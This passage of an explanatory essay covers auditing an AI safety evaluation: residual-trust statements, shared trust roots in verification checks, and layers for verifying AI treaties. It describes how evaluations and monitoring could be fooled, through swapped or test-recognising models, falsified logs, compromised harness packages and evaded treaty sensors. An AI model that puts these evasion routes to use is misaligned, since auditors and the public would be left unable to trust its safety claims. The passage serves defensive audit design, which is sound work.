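| Auditor | She did the checks and reported them honestly | The auditor | A second auditor, whom the developer did not choose, repeats the checks from saved records | Set aside her conclusions but keep the records |

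Some of the seven rows share a path. The 100 new requests support the rows for both the test set and the model's identity, so a developer that recognised the laboratory's account and gave it a more cautious model would undermine both. The proxy likewise supports the rows for both the harness and the log.

The harness and the signing key can also fail together. Cesarano and Monperrus examined 48 open-source projects typical of an AI system and found that they depended on 11,508 software packages, with about 392 million lines of code. They also describe an attack in early 2026 on LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to models, in which the attackers published a version that stole cloud credentials and other keys. A compromised package like that inside the harness could falsify replies and, if the signing key were on the same machine, steal the key. Keeping the key on a separate device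 would prevent the theft but not the false replies.

The claim about the model needs a date because providers can change a model without telling anyone. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months.

The auditor decided beforehand to raise an alarm if the public service gave harmful answers to six or more of the 100 new requests, and it gave three. A model with a true refusal rate of 98% on such requests would trigger the alarm about 1.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of only 90% would fail to trigger it about 6% of the time.

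The two outsiders found no mistakes in the 200 refusals they regraded. At 95% confidence, up to about 13 of the 980 answers graded as refusals could still be harmful. Even a small error rate matters because the published number of failures is only 20. If the outsiders had found four mistakes, the best estimate would have been about 20 more harmful answers, doubling the failures to about 40.

The auditor can now write the residual-trust statement:

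> Although all these checks passed, the result still rests on trust. The developer alone could have tested a more cautious model than the one it sells, then recognised the laboratory's 100 later requests and treated them differently. It could also have rehearsed during the hour before the test. The laboratory alone could have chosen requests that are easy to refuse. The developer and the auditor together could have falsified both records of the conversations. The grading program may have missed up to about 13 harmful answers, so the true score could be as low as 967. The test did not cover repeated attempts, other languages or tool use. This statement applies to March 3 and expires when the developer changes the model, its instructions or its filters.

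Improving the log would not rule out that the developer tested a different model from the one it serves to the public. Attested hardware could help if it covered both the test and the public service, but the statement would then have to name the chip's maker and anyone who could open the machines as trusted.

### Why a fourth check may add almost nothing

Suppose three checks on a log each miss 10% of hidden changes, again an illustrative figure. If their misses are independent, a hidden change has a 0.1% chance (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) of getting past all three.

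Now suppose that all three rely on the same signing key, and that in 2% of cases whoever made the change also controls the key. All three checks then pass, and the combined miss rate becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.02098,

or about 2.1%. A fourth check that uses the key lowers this only to 2.01%. But if the fourth check has a separate root and the same 10% miss rate, it catches nine-tenths of what the others miss, and the rate falls to about 0.2%.

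If *n* checks each miss a share *q* of changes and their common root fails with probability *r*, the combined miss rate is *r* + (1 − *r*)*q*<sup>*n*</sup>. Adding more checks cannot bring the rate below *r*.

| Checks that use the key | Miss rate if the key never fails | Miss rate if the key fails 2% of the time | The same, plus one check with a separate root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% | 1.18% |
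| 2 | 1% | 2.98% | 0.30% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.10% | 0.21% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.01% | 0.20% |

Together, one check that uses the key and one that has a separate trust root miss about 1.2% of changes. Checks that all rely on the key miss more than that, however many are used.

The calculation assumes that the checks miss changes independently of one another while the key is safe, and that they all fail if it isn't. It also assumes that the separate check's misses don't depend on whether the key is safe, and that its 10% miss rate includes failures of its own root. Someone who knew every check and designed a change to get past them all would break these assumptions. The miss rates can also be multiplied only when the checks look for the same change. Three checks on the log, for example, would not expose a leaked test set.

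Checks with a common root can look more independent than they are. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) tested a program that judges recorded traces of AI servers. Its verdict matched the reference in all 42 scenarios, and a second machine with different graphics chips gave the same result. But the program and the reference read the same recorded events, so a false event could have made both wrong. The paper therefore claims only that the program applied the specified rules to the trace.

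The five checks in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* have a similar limit. Someone with a stolen attestation key could invent an assessment, give it the right hashes and get it timestamped before any dispute, and the forgery would pass all five.

### Six ways to check an AI treaty

Governments that don't trust each other need checks with deliberately separate trust roots. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six "largely independent" layers for verifying compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of chips for months. It is a working paper without formal peer review and draws on published research and 18 expert interviews.

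| Layer | Source of the evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records from the chips | A flaw or backdoor in the chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Tampering with the taps, or encryption without a shared key |
| Analog sensors | Readings such as power use, combined with reruns of some of the work | Violations small enough to hide in the measurement error |
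| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who decide to report a violation | A small, loyal group of accomplices |
| Interviews | Staff who give a violation away by accident | Accomplices who lie well |
| National intelligence | Spying on people, computers and communications | Good counterintelligence |

The taps and sensors are separate from the AI chips so that a verifier does not have to rely on chips that the other side may have designed or made. Both sides would inspect the devices and could develop them together. The last three layers don't need new hardware. They could also expose attempts to defeat the first three, because tampering with chips usually takes several people.

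The roots still overlap in places. If a verifier reruns some of the work on the same kind of chip the suspect uses, a backdoor in that chip could falsify both runs. As safeguards, Baker and colleagues suggest converting the code to run on other hardware and comparing the results with a model of how the chip should behave. The three layers that depend on people could also fail together if a government used only a few well-vetted staff and watched them closely. That is difficult now, since the papers on GPT-4 and Gemini list 287 and 1,254 contributors, but automating AI research could make it easier.

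The number of layers is also a poor measure of safety if one part of the job is weakly covered. Each layer has to verify that declared AI work is described accurately, that it follows the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A violator needs to get past the checks on only one of these, so the overall chance of detection is roughly that of the weakest check. In the refusal test, money spent on the signing key is therefore largely wasted while the developer can still swap the model.

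Baker and colleagues expect that the technical layers could be evaded until researchers solve several problems and someone builds and tests the equipment. Their proposal is therefore better evidence of how to separate trust roots than of how well the separation would work.

### Boilerplate, attackers and cost

Companies could copy one another's statements until nobody reads them, and the Common Criteria gives some support to this worry. Seven of the eight assumptions about Windows 2000 came from a standard document, the Information Systems Security Organization's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999). That profile was intended for an "assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community", as quoted in *Data Protection and Security*, a course page from METU, a Turkish university. The Common Criteria's *collaborative Protection Profile for Network Devices* (2023) still lists an assumption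 called A.TRUSTED_ADMINISTRATOR. Standard wording can also make a product sound more secure than it is. In *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002) criticised the 1999 profile for calling its level of risk "moderate", and saw a tendency to "grade inflation" in the Common Criteria community's descriptions of its standards.

Even copied assumptions were useful, since The Register could use them to warn its readers within days. They also make exceptions easier to spot. CCMB's *Errata / Interpretation for CC:2022* (2025) contains a note that profiles and security targets don't all trust administrators equally, so a buyer can compare two products on that point. A statement about an AI evaluation should also include facts specific to that evaluation, such as the hour of advance access and the 13 possible mistakes. The statement is too general if it would be equally true of another company's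 result.

A detailed statement also helps attackers find weak points. The developer and its staff, the main suspects in most rows, already know them, but an outside thief may not. The public version can therefore include the fact that one signing key protects the log but omit which machine holds it. The auditor gets the full details. She should also keep unused test questions and the choice of samples secret, because her checks depend on surprise.

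Baker and colleagues give two reasons to think disclosure is tolerable. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, even though this could have helped the other side choose targets. And one expert they interviewed described a hardware security laboratory that does about 90% of its attack testing on open-source systems, partly because these are easier to study. Disclosure thus helps people repair weaknesses as well as exploit them, but only if somebody acts on what they find.

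Outside records also cost money and can expose private or dangerous information. The auditor's proxy would store at least 20 harmful answers, some of which might help a criminal. A witness is cheaper and safer because it receives only a hash, but the hash doesn't reveal what the model answered. A shop that issues $40 refunds doesn't need the guarded computers or sensors that Baker and colleagues discuss for treaties. They suggest a group of computers, guarded by both sides, that could analyse secret data and release little more than "pass" or "fail". They also point out that a sensor on every AI chip would require millions of devices, while one on each rack would cost less but measure less precisely.

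### When to stop

An auditor can stop adding checks when no party with a reason to falsify the claim could do so alone, and when the next check would cost more than the loss it is expected to prevent. That loss should include harm to everyone who relies on the claim, because a false safety score may harm the public much more than it harms the developer.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone has secretly changed the log, and that missing the change would cost $10 million. If three checks already rely on one key, adding a fourth that relies on the same key prevents an expected loss of about $440, while adding one with a separate root prevents about $9,400. If the possible loss is $1 billion, the figures are about $44,000 and $944,000, so the separate check may be worth buying even if it is expensive. The auditor should subtract the cost of false alarms from these savings. Four checks that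 each wrongly flag 1% of clean records, independently of one another, would together flag nearly 4%.

The 5% is a guess, and an auditor who distrusts it can try 1% and 20% to see whether her decision changes. She should not use the calculation to justify trusting a link that the suspect controls alone. If no practical check covers that link, she has to narrow the claim.

In the refusal test, the developer could still have swapped the model without anyone's help. If readers will take "the model" to mean the one they can buy, the auditor can't just write "the model refused 980 of 1,000 harmful requests." Without evidence linking the test to the public service, she can sign a narrower statement: "The model that answered on March 3 refused between 967 and 980 of the 1,000 requests."
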